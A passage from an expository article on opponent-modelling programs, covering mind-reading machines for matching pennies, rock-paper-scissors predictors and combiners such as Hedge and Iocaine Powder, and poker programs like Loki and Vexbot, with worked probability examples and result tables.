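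A program can use fewer rows by grouping similar histories, as Shannon did. In rock-paper-scissors, it can record whether the opponent stayed, upgraded or downgraded instead of which move they played. This cuts the 81 histories for *k* = 2 to 27. Grouping works well if the opponent treats the three moves alike, but badly if they have habits tied to one move, such as returning to rock after every loss.

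A predictor can also vary how many past plays it uses, depending on the data. Breazu and colleagues wrote one for matching pennies that labels each of the opponent's plays by whether the opponent repeated or changed their choice, and whether they won or lost. It looks for earlier occurrences of the latest label, then of the last two labels, then the last three, and so on, stopping when a sequence has appeared fewer than twice before. It predicts from the longest sequence whose record favours one choice over the other, and plays at random if none does.

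After 200 plays, this predictor had beaten SEER by an average of 112.6 to 87.4 and Shannon's machine by 113.7 to 86.3, and it won all ten games against each. After 50 plays, it was still behind in some games. In its 2,000 predictions against Shannon's machine, it relied most often on the last three plays (671 times). It used the last five only 12 times and never found a longer sequence to use.

The new predictor's longer memory may not be the only reason it won. SEER and Shannon's machine record what the opponent did or, equivalently, which reply would have beaten it. The new predictor instead counts which choice would have won for the opponent and expects the opponent to make it. Breazu and colleagues suggest that counting actual choices might work better against people, but they did not test this. They report that their predictor usually beat the people who tried it, though there were too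 few games for reliable figures.

Many later programs run several predictors together so that they don't have to settle on one memory length. *The Mind Reader Game*, an online opponent, includes some strategies taken directly from the two Bell Labs machines.

### From accuracy to profit

Suppose a program for rock-paper-scissors predicts correctly with probability *a* and always plays the counter to its prediction. It wins whenever the prediction is right. If the opponent's other two moves are equally likely when it is wrong, it ties half of those rounds and loses the other half. Its average profit per round is therefore

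*a* − (1 − *a*)/2 = (3*a* − 1)/2

Random guessing has an accuracy of one third and earns nothing. An accuracy of 0.40 earns 0.10 per round, 0.50 earns 0.25, and perfect prediction earns 1.

Matching pennies has no ties, so every wrong prediction loses and the average profit per play is *a* − (1 − *a*) = 2*a* − 1, where *a* is the prediction accuracy. Random guessing is right half the time, and a program needs an accuracy of 0.55 to earn 0.10 per play. By this formula, Shannon's machine earned about 0.10 per play from SEER in the original match and about 0.13 in the simulations.

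A rock-paper-scissors program that predicts moves with an accuracy of 0.40 wins 40% of rounds, ties 30% and loses 30%, so it gains an average of 0.10 points per round. The result of a single round has a standard deviation of about 0.83. Over 300 rounds, the program's expected lead is 30 points, with a standard deviation of 0.83 × √300, or about 14, and it would finish behind in about 2% of matches. Over 100 rounds, its expected lead is 10 points, with a standard deviation of about 8, and it would finish behind in roughly one match in ten.

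The formula fails when the program's errors do not split evenly. For example, an opponent might play rock with probability 0.40, scissors with probability 0.38 and paper with probability 0.22. Paper counters rock, the most likely move, but loses to scissors, so it earns only 0.40 − 0.38 = 0.02 on average. Playing rock earns 0.38 − 0.22 = 0.16.

Let *p* be the probability of the move that the opponent's most likely move beats. If the most likely move is rock, *p* is the probability of scissors. The program should play the most likely move itself when *p* is above one third, and the counter to that move when *p* is below one third. A program that keeps only its best guess cannot apply this rule, so it should use the estimated probabilities of all three moves.

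### Slow learning

An algorithm that predicts from a table gains little until the table's rows contain enough data. Suppose an opponent makes one favourite response half the time in each situation, and each of the other two a quarter of the time. Countering the favourite then gains 0.25 per round on average.

After three observations of a situation, a program that picks the most frequent move, breaking ties at random, finds the player's favourite about 56% of the time. It gains an average of 0.25 when it is right and loses an average of 0.125 when it is wrong, so its expected profit is 0.56 × 0.25 − 0.44 × 0.125, or about 0.09. After ten observations it finds the favourite about 73% of the time and earns about 0.15.

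A program needs about 30 rounds to observe each row of a three-row table ten times, and about 810 rounds to do the same for a table with 81 rows. No match in the experiments on human play lasted that long, so a program with the larger table would spend most of a typical match learning and have little time left to exploit what it had learned.

### Players who change their habits

Old data can mislead a program when a player's habits change. LiteratePrograms' *Mind reading machine (AWK)*, a short program based on Shannon's memo, keeps a running tally for each of the eight situations. It adds one when the player repeats their choice and subtracts one when they change it. Unlike SEER's counter, the tally has no upper or lower limit. If the tally has reached 20 when the player starts changing their choice every time, the program will make 19 wrong predictions in that situation before it begins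 to hedge.

Shannon's two-response memory avoids this problem but uses little of what the machine has seen. Suppose a player repeats their choice in some situation with probability *p*, independently each time. The machine's prediction then depends on the last two responses:

- Both were repeats, with probability *p*². The machine predicts a repeat and is right with probability *p*.
- Both were changes, with probability (1 − *p*)². The machine predicts a change and is right with probability 1 − *p*.
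- They differed, with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). The machine chooses at random and is right half the time.

The machine's overall accuracy is *p*² + (1 − *p*)², where *p* is the probability that the player repeats. For a player who repeats 70% of the time, the machine is right 58% of the time and earns 0.16 per play. A program that had seen enough plays to predict a repeat every time would be right 70% of the time and earn 0.40 per play. The best memory length depends on how often a player changes, with shorter memories better for players who change often, but a single table has to use one length for everybody.

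### Opponents who know the rule

A player who knows exactly how a program works can anticipate its predictions. According to *Electronic mind reader*, the best possible play against Shannon's machine is to repeat a pattern of behaviour twice and then break it, which wins by three to one.

A player who knows the machine's rules can win 75% of the time. When the player's last two responses in a situation agree, the machine's next choice is certain, and the player wins by doing the opposite. The last two responses then differ, so on the next visit to that situation the machine plays at random and the player wins half the time. If the player repeats the previous response on that visit, the last two agree again and the next visit is a sure win. Sure wins and even chances therefore alternate in each situation. Nobody can average more than 75% in the long run, because the machine always plays at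 random on the visit after a sure win.

Poundstone told Mother Jones that Shannon beat the machine by running its algorithm in his head and doing the opposite of what it would predict. This is extremely difficult, because the player has to track all sixteen responses in the machine's memory.

The random choices limit how much an informed opponent can win against Shannon's machine. A simpler device could always predict that the player will do what they last did in the same situation. Against the steady player described above, it would be right *p*² + (1 − *p*)² of the time, the same as Shannon's machine, while using half the memory. But because it would never choose at random, an informed opponent would beat it on every play, whereas Shannon's machine would lose an average of 0.5 per play to the same opponent. A basic Markov program for rock-paper-scissors has the same weakness as the simpler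 device. Once its table favours one move in every row, an opponent who keeps an identical table can win every round.

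## Combining predictors and anticipating counter-prediction

Many programs run several predictors at once and choose among them during the match. In rock-paper-scissors, once the opponent's move appears, the program can work out what every predictor would have scored, including those it did not follow.

### The exponential-weights rule

If a program always follows the predictor with the best record so far, an opponent who can compute the same records can exploit it by working out which predictor it will use next. Suppose a program for matching pennies has two predictors, one that always recommends heads and one that always recommends tails. Such an opponent can make the program lose every play of a 300-play match. Exactly one of the two predictors wins each play, so following the better one throughout would have won at least 150 plays.

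The exponential-weights rule, which the computer scientists Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire named Hedge, avoids this by choosing at random while favouring predictors with better records. It measures each result as a loss between 0 and 1. In rock-paper-scissors, a win counts as 0, a tie as 0.5 and a defeat as 1. With *N* predictors and a learning rate η, the rule works as follows:

1. Give every predictor a weight of 1.
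2. Pick a predictor at random, with a probability equal to its share of the total weight, and play the move it recommends.
3. When the opponent's move appears, work out the loss ℓ that each predictor's recommendation would have brought.
4. Multiply each predictor's weight by *e*^(−ηℓ) and return to step 2.

A predictor with a total loss of *L* has a weight of *e*^(−η*L*). Suppose η is 0.25 and three predictors have total losses of 7, 9 and 12. Their weights are 0.174, 0.105 and 0.050, so the program follows them with probabilities of 53%, 32% and 15%. If the first and third recommend paper and the second recommends rock, the program plays paper 68% of the time and rock 32%.

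Hedge comes with a limit on its regret, which here means how much more it loses than the best single predictor in hindsight. The proof tracks the total weight, which starts at *N*. In a round where the program's expected loss is ℓ, the total shrinks to at most *e*^(−ηℓ + η²/8) times its previous size, by a standard inequality called Hoeffding's lemma. After *T* rounds with a total expected loss of *L*(Hedge), the total weight is at most *N* × *e*^(−η*L*(Hedge) + η²*T*/8). It also cannot be smaller than the best predictor's own weight, *e*^(−η*L*(best)). Comparing the two and taking logarithms gives

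*L*(Hedge) − *L*(best) ≤ (ln *N*)/η + η*T*/8

The right side is smallest when η = √(8 ln *N* / *T*), where it equals √(*T* ln *N* / 2).

With 10 predictors and 300 rounds, the limit is √(300 × 2.303 / 2), or about 18.6. A round of rock-paper-scissors scores between −1 and +1 point, a range twice as wide as the loss scale, so the expected shortfall is at most about 37 points. If the best predictor would have earned 0.25 points per round, or 75 in total, Hedge earns at least about 38 on average. If it would have earned only 0.10 per round, or 30 in total, Hedge could still lose about 7 on average. These are worst cases, and the shortfall is usually smaller.

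The limit per round falls in longer matches, because the total grows only with the square root of the number of rounds. Over 1,000 rounds the total is 68 points, or 0.07 per round, compared with 0.12 over 300 rounds. Increasing the number of predictors from 10 to 60 raises the 300-round limit only from 37 points to 50. A designer can also include uniform random play as an eleventh predictor. The program's expected loss over 300 rounds then cannot exceed 38 points against any opponent, because random play breaks even on average.

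The guarantee compares Hedge with a single predictor used for the whole match, given the moves the opponent actually made. This guarantee is weak when one predictor works well in the first half of a match and another in the second. Elliott's *Online MindReader Game Utilizing Weighted Hedging Trees* describes a public matching-pennies website, built under Freund's supervision, that uses a method from this family.

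### Choosing by recent results

A program can adapt faster if it ignores old results. Lei Wang, Wenbin Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-AI competing and winning against humans in iterated Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, tested such a program on 52 students at Zhejiang University, who each played it for 300 rounds. Against 41 of the students it ran five Markov models, with memories of one to five moves, and against the other 11 it ran ten, with memories of one to ten moves. Before each round, it added up what each model would have scored over the last five rounds, or the last ten in the ten-model version, and used the model with the highest total.

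In one of the paper's examples, the one-move model had scored 2 over eight rounds and the four-move model had scored 0. Over the last five rounds, the one-move model had scored 0 and the four-move model 3, so the program switched to the four-move model.

Five rounds are very little evidence, however. If one model averages 0.25 per round in the long run, another averages zero, and their results are independent, the worse model will be strictly ahead over a given five rounds a quarter of the time. Over 50 rounds this falls to about 6%, but the program would then react slowly when a player changed habits.

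The paper's main claim is that the program beat more than 95% of its opponents, or at least 50 of the 52. A win means finishing with more rounds won than lost, by any margin. The five-model version finished 37 points ahead on average and the ten-model version 36, or about 0.12 per round. In the most lopsided match, the program won 198 rounds, tied 55 and lost 47. The students' slight preference for rock explains only part of the program's lead. They played rock about 107 times, paper 96 and scissors 97, so always choosing paper would have gained about 10 points.

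Luck gives a 300-round match a standard deviation of about 14 points. Lei Wang and colleagues dismiss one player's 4-point win over the program as not statistically meaningful, and the program's own narrow wins should be dismissed for the same reason. In the 11 matches it played with ten models, its margins ranged from 8 to 73 points, and four were under 28 points, or two standard deviations. The average lead is far too large to be luck, but the 95% figure includes matches that could easily go the other way if replayed.

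For those 11 students, the paper also lists what each model would have scored by itself.

| Program | Average score over 300 rounds |
|---|---|
| One-move model | 25.0 |
| Two-move model | 40.1 |
| Three-move model | 44.7 |
| Four-move model | 47.7 |
| Five-move model | 38.4 |
| Average of all ten models | 29.3 |
| Combination of all ten | 35.6 |

The four-move model alone would have beaten all 11 students and outscored the combination against nine. The comparison somewhat favors this model, because it was chosen afterward as the best of ten. The students were also responding to the combination's moves and might have played differently against a single model. Still, the data do not show that combining models worked better than using one well-chosen memory length.

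Combining models makes sense because the best model length differed so much between people, from one move for one student to seven for another and ten for a third. A program given each student's best model in advance would have averaged 57 points, about 21 more than the combination. Against one student, the combination scored 8, while the two-move model would have scored 58. That 50-point gap exceeds Hedge's maximum average shortfall of 37 points, although Hedge could also fall further behind in a single unlucky match.

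The ten-move model averaged 20 points, which is puzzling. Sequences of ten moves should rarely recur within 300 rounds, so the model should mostly have been guessing. Either these students often repeated long sequences, or the program handled unfamiliar ones in a way the paper does not describe.

The students knew they were playing a computer program. Each received 5 yuan for attending, plus 0.30 yuan for each win and 0.15 for each tie. Random play would have earned 50 yuan on average, and a student who finished 37 points behind earned about 44. Being predictable therefore cost the typical player about 11% of their pay, a modest incentive to try harder.

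### Iocaine Powder

Choosing among predictors does not help against an opponent who anticipates the choice. Programmers faced this problem in September 1999, when Darse Billings of the University of Alberta held the first international computer competition in rock-paper-scissors. Bédard-Couture and Kharma explain in *Playing Iterated Rock-Paper-Scissors with an Evolutionary Algorithm* that every program played every other for 1,000 rounds. One ranking totaled the points from all matches. The other counted matches won and treated any margin of up to 50 points, about two standard deviations for random play, as a tie.

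Billings also entered deliberately weak programs, such as one that always played rock. A program that played uniformly at random would roughly break even with all of them, while its rivals collected hundreds of points. Billings (2000) calls exploiting such tendencies an easily understood form of opponent modelling. He expected opponent modelling to be essential for world-class poker too, though Libratus later reached that level in two-player poker without it.

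The winner was Iocaine Powder, by Dan Egnor. According to a report quoted by Boing Boing (2002), it took first place in all 25 runs of the open tournament and in all six sets of the other tournament. Its predictors include random guessing, move frequencies and history matching at six lengths, according to *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023).

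History matching finds the previous occurrence of the most recent run of moves and predicts the move that followed it. Daniel Lu's *Rock paper scissors algorithms* gives the example of an opponent whose last six moves were rock, paper, scissors, rock, paper, rock. The same six moves had occurred earlier in the match, followed by scissors, so the program predicts scissors.

Iocaine Powder's main innovation was to use every prediction in several ways. Suppose a predictor expects the opponent to play rock:

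- The direct counter is paper.
- An opponent who expects paper will play scissors, so the program should play rock.
- An opponent who expects that rock will play paper, so the program should play scissors.
- An opponent who expects those scissors will play rock, so the program should play paper, which is the direct counter again.

The sequence repeats because there are only three moves. If rock, paper and scissors are numbered 0, 1 and 2, each move beats the one before it, and rock beats scissors. The direct counter to a predicted move *x* is *x* + 1, and each further level of counter-prediction adds 2, wrapping from 2 back to 0. At successive levels the program therefore plays *x* + 1, *x*, *x* + 2 and then *x* + 1 again, so it has only three replies to consider however far ahead the opponent thinks.

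Picking the wrong level can erase the gain from a good prediction or turn it into a loss. Suppose the opponent does not try to outguess the program, and plays the predicted move half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time. The direct counter then averages 0.25 per round, the next level averages 0 and the last averages -0.25. The right level isn't known in advance, so the program has to infer it from results.

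The opponent may also be predicting the program. Iocaine Powder therefore runs each predictor on its own past moves, to see what an opponent using the same method would infer. If the predictor expects Iocaine Powder to play paper, such an opponent will play scissors, and Iocaine Powder should play rock. If the opponent anticipates rock and plays paper, Iocaine Powder should play scissors, and if the opponent anticipates that too and plays rock, it should play paper. The basic Markov program has no such defence against an opponent who copies its table.

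Each predictor yields six strategies, three from the opponent's moves and three from the program's own. Iocaine Powder scores them all and plays the one that would have done best so far. The program's name comes from *The Princess Bride*, which features a battle of wits over poisoned wine, and players call the method "Sicilian reasoning". *Rock Paper Scissors is not solved, in practice*, a forum post by a hobbyist programmer, describes later variants that give recent rounds more weight, including some that learn how far back to look.

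Rivals had the source code for Egnor's Iocaine Powder before the second competition in July 2000, yet it still finished third, according to the International Computer Games Association's *Roshambo* page. The winner, Andrzej Nagorko's Greenberg, added more predictors to the same design. When Bédard-Couture and Kharma examined a later online league in 2019, the second-placed program was still very similar to Iocaine Powder, and the best neural network ranked 39th.

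### Levels of reasoning in matching pennies

Economists use a similar idea to describe people. In cognitive hierarchy theory, a level-0 player follows a simple instinct, a level-1 player makes the best reply to level 0, and so on. Tian, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Beating humans in a penny-matching game by leveraging cognitive hierarchy theory*, built a matching-pennies program that estimates a person's level and how it changes. The person wins by matching the program's choice. At level 0, each side expects the other to repeat its last choice. The higher levels then produce these rules for the person:

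| Level | Person's next choice | After a win | After a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | the program's last choice | repeats | changes |
| 1 | the opposite of their own last choice | changes | changes |
| 2 | the opposite of the program's last choice | changes | repeats |
| 3 | their own last choice | repeats | repeats |

Level 4 is the same as level 0. The program assumes that the person follows their current level 95% of the time and may move to another level after each result. Four unknown probabilities describe those moves, and the program considers five values for each. Combined with the four possible levels, these values give 2,500 hypotheses. After every play, the program applies Bayes' rule, which raises the probability of the hypotheses that predicted the person's choice and lowers that of the others.

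The program then favours the side its hypotheses suggest the person will avoid, but adds some randomness so that the person cannot easily work out the method. When the hypotheses split evenly between repeating and changing, it chooses each side half the time.

Thirty volunteers each played two 150-round games for virtual coins, one against this program and one against uniform random play. Tian and colleagues varied the order and did not tell the volunteers about the difference. The program beat 27 of the 30. A program with no advantage would do that well only about four times in a million. The program's average lead grew throughout the game, while the random program's stayed near zero, as the theory predicts. This comparison makes the experiment more informative than Lei Wang's, which had no such control.

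The result does not show that people reason in levels. The four levels are the four possible ways to repeat or change after a win and after a loss, and level 0 is the same as win-stay, lose-shift. Shannon's machine used the same information in 1953. Tian and colleagues found that their program won only slightly faster against simulated players who followed the model exactly than it had against people, and they take this as indirect support for the model. But they did not play an ordinary Markov program against the same volunteers, and a program that only tracked habits might have done equally well.

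### A benchmark built from the competition programs

Results against people depend on who volunteers, so they are hard to compare across experiments. Lanctot and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere assembled a fixed set of opponents from 43 programs of the two competitions, including Iocaine Powder, Greenberg and 18 of the deliberately simple entries. A new program plays matches of 1,000 rounds against them and receives two scores:

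- Population return is its average number of points per match against all 43 programs.
- Within-population exploitability is the most that any one of the 43 wins from it.

Subtracting the second from the first gives an aggregate score that penalises a program for losing badly to a strong opponent, even if it wins heavily against weak ones. The table includes later results from *Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li and colleagues, 2026).

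| Program | Population return | Within-population exploitability | Aggregate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenberg | 288.2 | 3.6 | 284.5 |
| Iocaine Powder | 255.0 | 5.0 | 250.0 |
| PopRL, trained on the 43 programs | 258.0 | 11.0 | 247.0 |
| Chinchilla 70B, a language model | 201.0 | 45.8 | 155.2 |
| Regret minimiser with six simple strategies | 164.8 | 16.3 | 148.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B, a language model | 193.2 | 67.2 | 126.0 |
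| Code written by Gemini 2.5 Pro (best version) | 159.8 | 37.7 | 122.1 |
| Q-learning with ten rounds of memory | −0.5 | 8.6 | −9.1 |
| Uniform random play | 0.0 | 9.3 | −9.3 |
| Always rock | −610.2 | 1,000.0 | −1,610.2 |

Random play has an exploitability above zero only because the measure picks out its unluckiest result. Q-learning estimates the value of each move by trial and error, and here it trained against another copy of itself. It learned to avoid losing without learning to win, so it scored much like equilibrium play. (Lanctot and colleagues print its aggregate as +8.1, but their own two measures give −9.1, the figure that Hennes and colleagues use.)

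The regret minimiser belongs to the same family as Hedge. It chooses among six strategies: the opponent's last move, its own last move, and the moves that beat or lose to each. Iocaine Powder's method derives the same six from a predictor that expects everyone to repeat their last move. The regret minimiser also has a guarantee for every stretch of the match, which helps when an opponent changes habits. Versions that instead learned separately for each of the 81 possible two-round histories won slightly more on average, but their worst losses were 100 to 155 points.

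PopRL is a neural network that trained against a copy of itself and the same 43 programs it was tested on, and practised identifying which opponent it faced. Its score therefore reflects familiarity with those programs. A similar network averaged about 220 points per match when it had trained on all 43 programs, but only 120 to 130 against ten programs that were left out of its training.

The language models were not trained on the task. Lanctot and colleagues gave Chinchilla, a model family from 2022, a one-line description of the game and the list of past moves, and prompted it for the next move. A program then played the counter to the opponent move that the model rated most probable. Between the 7-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions, the average return rose only from 198.6 to 201.0, but the worst loss fell from 165.4 points to 45.8. The larger model's advantage was almost entirely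 that strong opponents exploited it less.

Hennes and colleagues used a language model to write the playing programs instead. In each of 20 cycles, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a program to beat an equilibrium mixture of its earlier programs, without seeing the 43 test opponents. The best version of the method revised each losing program up to ten times. A more powerful evolutionary search produced programs that were harder to exploit but earned only 50.5 points per match. The researchers attribute this to the equilibrium mixture, which gives weak programs little weight and so barely rewards the search for exploiting them.

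Neither paper reports a learning program or language model that outscored Iocaine Powder or Greenberg overall. Both tests used language models from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

The exploitability figures also understate how much an informed opponent could win, because they depend on which programs are in the set. When Lanctot and colleagues trained learning programs to beat each of the 43, the average worst loss rose from 316 points to 420. The gap is far wider for the Chinchilla player, whose exploitability figure is 45.8 points. It makes no random choices, so an opponent running the same model on the same list of moves could predict every choice and win all 1,000 rounds.

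## Modelling an opponent whose cards are hidden

A rock-paper-scissors program can check its predictors against the opponent's move after every round. This is often impossible in poker, because the opponent's actions depend on two cards that may never be revealed.

### Why poker opponents are harder to learn

A player who folds does not show their cards. Billings, Davidson and colleagues (2006), in *Game-Tree Search with Adaptation in Stochastic Imperfect-Information Games*, point out that the player may have had a weak hand and little choice, rightly given up a strong hand that was losing, or thrown away the best hand by mistake. The player's earlier bets in that hand are just as hard to interpret. Players reveal their cards only when both stay in to the end, so a program that learns only from revealed hands has too many strong ones in its data.

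Luck also hides the effect of good and bad decisions. The same researchers give a standard deviation of about 30 mbb for matches of 40,000 hands of heads-up limit hold'em, which implies about 6 big blinds for a single hand. A player with an advantage of 50 mbb expects to be 10 big blinds ahead after 200 hands, but the standard deviation of that result is about 85 big blinds. The expected lead reaches two standard deviations only after roughly 58,000 hands. A rock-paper-scissors program that earns 0.10 per round reaches the same threshold in under 300 rounds.

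*Bayes' Bluff* (Southey, Bowling and colleagues, 2012) assumes that a match against a person may last only two or three hundred hands. It adds that Texas hold'em has so many possible situations that a player will almost never face exactly the same one twice. A table like Shannon's, which relies on situations recurring, would stay almost empty. A poker program therefore has to treat different situations as if they were alike, and its success depends on how well it groups them.

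### A bluff on the last round

A single bet can show how much a player gains by knowing an opponent and loses by being wrong. Suppose the pot holds 100 chips on the last round. One player, the bettor, holds either a sure winner or a sure loser and bets 100. The other player, the caller, has a middling hand that beats only a bluff.

Calling wins 200 (the pot plus the bet) if the bettor is bluffing and loses 100 otherwise. If a third of the bets are bluffs, calling earns an average of 1/3 × 200 − 2/3 × 100 = 0, the same as folding. A bluff wins 100 if the caller folds and loses 100 if the caller calls, so it averages 0 when the caller calls half the time. In equilibrium, a third of the bets are bluffs and the caller calls half of all bets.

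Now suppose the caller calls only 40% of the time. Each bluff earns 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = 20 on average, so the bettor should bluff with every losing hand. If the caller notices and starts calling every bet, each bluff loses 100, which cancels the average profit from five earlier bluffs.

The table gives the bettor's average winnings, including the pot, when winning and losing hands are equally common. In that case, the equilibrium strategy is to bet every winning hand and bluff with half the losing ones.

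| Bettor's strategy | Caller calls 40% | Caller calls 50% | Caller always calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bluff with half of the losing hands | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| Bluff with every losing hand | 80 | 75 | 50 |

Exploiting the cautious caller earns 5 chips more per hand than equilibrium play, but if the caller adapts, the same strategy earns 25 fewer.

The bettor needs to see about 100 of the caller's decisions before the difference between 40% and 50% reaches two standard errors. If such a decision comes up once in ten hands, that takes about 1,000 hands.

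Modelling the opponent is harder for the caller than for the bettor. The bettor sees a call or a fold after every bet, but the caller finds out whether a bet was a bluff only by calling it. A caller who wrongly concludes that the bettor never bluffs will fold every time and never see the evidence that would correct the mistake.

### Estimating the hidden cards

A program can use an opponent's history to estimate which cards they are likely to hold. Loki, a University of Alberta program, did this in limit hold'em games with up to ten players. *Opponent Modeling in Poker* (Billings, Papp and colleagues, 1998) calls it the first successful use of opponent modelling to improve a realistic game-playing program.

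Suppose Loki holds the ace of diamonds and the queen of clubs, and the flop is the three of hearts, the four of clubs and the jack of hearts. An opponent could hold any of 1,081 pairs of cards. Loki's hand beats 628 of them, ties with 9 and loses to 444, so if every pair were equally likely, it would have a 58.5% chance of being ahead, counting ties as half. The pairs are not equally likely, because the opponent would have folded many of them before the flop and would bet only some of the rest.

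Loki corrects for this as follows:

1. It gives each pair a starting weight, using the opponent's record of folding, calling and raising before the flop.
2. When the opponent acts after the flop, Loki estimates from their record how strong a hand they usually need for that action.
3. It leaves the weights of clearly strong enough hands unchanged and multiplies those of clearly weaker hands by 0.01. Hands in between get a factor between 0.01 and 1.
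4. It recalculates its chance of being ahead, counting each pair in proportion to its weight.

In the paper's example, the opponent usually needs a strength of about 0.6, give or take 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1 to bet. The queen and ten of spades have a starting weight of 0.90 but a strength of only 0.22 on this flop, so a bet reduces their weight to about 0.01. The ace and jack of clubs make a pair of jacks with a strength of 0.94, so they keep their full weight of 1. The five and two of hearts also keep their weight, because the measure of strength includes the chance of improving and several cards would complete a straight or a flush.

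Loki learned each opponent's habits by sorting their actions into 36 categories by type, cost and betting round. Papp (1998) explains in a thesis on the program that Loki mixed its observations with preset defaults until it had 20 observations for a given context. It did not use the cards that opponents revealed at the end of a hand, which are the most direct evidence of how they play.

In one test, a copy of Loki with individual opponent models played 100,000 hands against nine copies with only a crude estimate of which hands people play. With a two-dollar big blind, it finished about $5,000 ahead, or 25 mbb per hand. In another test, a version that kept a separate record for each opponent won more than a version that used one model for all of them.

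The evidence from games against people was much weaker. Loki played on an online server for imaginary money, and versions with and without the new modelling both won consistently. Billings and colleagues had too few results to tell whether modelling helped, partly because the outcome depended heavily on who was playing. They also warned that people are less predictable than the programs in their simulations and are themselves good at modelling opponents.

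### Learning what a betting sequence means

The Alberta group's next major modelling program, Vexbot, played heads-up limit hold'em. For every betting sequence, it recorded how often the opponent then folded, called or raised, and how strong their hand was whenever they showed it. It then looked ahead through the possible continuations of a hand, averaging over the opponent's likely actions at their decisions and usually choosing the action with the highest expected payoff at its own.

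An example from the 2006 paper shows how the record affects a decision. The pot holds 4 big blinds on the last round. Vexbot bets 2, and the opponent raises by another 2. In the record, the opponent bluffed 20% of the time after this sequence and otherwise had a strong hand.

Suppose Vexbot has a middling hand that beats only a bluff. If it folds, it loses the 4 big blinds it has already put in. If it calls, it will have put in 6 and will win a pot of 12 one time in five, for an average result of 0.2 × 12 − 6 = −3.6, so calling is better by 0.4 big blinds. Against an opponent who never bluffed here, calling would lose 6 and folding would be right.

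Calling and folding break even when one raise in six is a bluff. A program would need nearly 600 showdowns after this one sequence to separate a bluffing rate of 20% from the break-even rate of about 17% by two standard errors. A mistake this close to the break-even point loses little, but the calculation shows how slowly a program learns if it treats every sequence separately.

Each player has 6,561 betting sequences that end in a showdown, so Vexbot also pools data from similar sequences. Its coarsest grouping sorts them only by total number of raises, into nine groups. The more observations Vexbot has of the exact sequence, the less it relies on the groups. With five observations of the exact sequence and 20 in the next group, the exact sequence gets about 23% of the weight, that group gets about 50%, and broader groups get the rest.

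Strong players also change their style during a session, so Vexbot gradually discounts old data. In one of its settings, each new observation reduces the weight of earlier ones by 5%, which gives the latest 20 nearly two-thirds of the total weight.

Billings and colleagues compared Vexbot with Sparbot, a fixed program that approximates equilibrium play, in matches of at least 40,000 hands. The smaller bet in limit hold'em equals the big blind, so their results convert directly to mbb.

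| Opponent | Vexbot's win rate (mbb) | Sparbot's win rate (mbb) |
|---|---|---|
| Hobbybot, which adapts slowly | 349 | 33 |
| Poki, a program designed for ten-player games | 601 | 93 |
| Jagbot, which follows fixed formulas | 477 | 59 |
| A program that always calls | 1,042 | 474 |
| A program that always raises | 2,983 | 1,354 |

Vexbot won at least twice as much as Sparbot from each of these opponents, and between six and eleven times as much from the first three. Against the last two, it won close to the maximum possible.

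Vexbot also beat Sparbot by 52 mbb. With a standard deviation of 30, that result alone is only moderately strong evidence, but a later version won by 145 mbb. Vexbot usually needed several thousand hands to find Sparbot's weaknesses, far more than a person would normally play. Because Sparbot never changed its strategy, Vexbot had unlimited time to find a weakness and could then keep using it.

Four people also played Vexbot:

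| Player | Hands | Vexbot's win rate (mbb) |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 3,739 | −22 |
| Intermediate | 1,507 | 136 |
| Intermediate | 821 | 440 |
| Intermediate | 773 | 371 |

Billings and colleagues call these results anecdotal. If luck affected the results as much as in the matches between programs, the expert's result has a standard deviation of about 100 mbb and is consistent with either player being better. Vexbot's combined lead over the three intermediate players is about 2.5 standard deviations, which is hard to explain by luck. But some people quit because losing frustrated them, and matches that end during a person's bad run make the program look stronger than it is.

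Vexbot's win rate against people rose markedly after the first 200 to 400 hands. The researchers presume its opponent models had begun to help by then, but tiredness or frustration in the human players could have had the same effect.

### Updating beliefs about a whole strategy

In *Bayes' Bluff* (2005), Southey and colleagues instead start with a prior, which assigns a probability to each strategy the opponent might be using. After every hand, they update these probabilities with Bayes' rule, as in Tian and colleagues' matching-pennies program.

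Let β be a possible strategy. If the opponent shows their cards, the probability of β is multiplied by the probability that β would have taken the observed actions with those cards. If the cards stay hidden, the program averages over all the cards *D* the opponent could have held:

new probability of β ∝ old probability of β × Σ over *D* of [*P*(*D*) × probability that β takes the observed actions with *D*]

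The symbol ∝ means that the program afterwards rescales all the results so that they sum to one.

Suppose an opponent is equally likely to be an honest player, who bets with every strong hand and no others, or a bluffer, who bets with every hand. Half of all hands are strong. The opponent bets and the program folds. An honest player would have bet half the time and a bluffer every time, so the probability that the opponent is a bluffer rises from 1/2 to 2/3, even though the program never saw the opponent's cards.

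If the program had called instead and seen a weak hand, it would know that the opponent was a bluffer. Seeing a strong hand would leave the probability at 1/2, because both kinds of opponent always bet strong hands. The program still learns something when the cards stay hidden, but less than it can learn by seeing them.

The approach also makes a program less likely to get stuck folding too often. Southey and colleagues found that a version of Vexbot could infer from a few unlucky hands that its opponent would always show a winning hand. It then folded so often that it never saw the hands that would have corrected this error. No strategy can guarantee a winning hand, so a program that considers only possible strategies cannot make that inference.

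The prior matters most in large games. For Texas hold'em, a poker expert described a player's style with a few numbers, such as how strong a hand the player needs to raise and how often they bluff compared with equilibrium play. A second set of numbers describes how the opponent thinks the program plays. One observed bluff then changes the program's estimate of how the opponent plays in many situations, which partly makes up for how rarely any one situation recurs. However, the program may generalise wrongly if the opponent's style does not fit the expert's description.

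Considering every possible strategy would take too long, so the program drew 1,000 from the prior before each match. In Leduc poker, the six-card game, one of them came to dominate the posterior in fewer than 20 hands.

Southey and colleagues tested the method only on other programs, in matches of 200 hands. In Leduc, it won more than the Vexbot-style program against opponents drawn from its own prior, which the researchers acknowledge is its best possible case. In Texas hold'em, it had only a slight advantage late in the matches, again against opponents drawn from its prior. The method also assumes that the opponent never changes strategy, which the researchers call unrealistic.

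### Starting from equilibrium

A program that has no data on its opponent must start with an assumption about how the opponent plays. In *Game Theory-Based Opponent Modeling in Large Imperfect-Information Games*, Ganzfried and Sandholm (2011) started with equilibrium play. Their program computed an equilibrium strategy in advance, combined it with the opponent's observed action frequencies to model the opponent, and played a best response to that model. It updated both the model and the response during the match.

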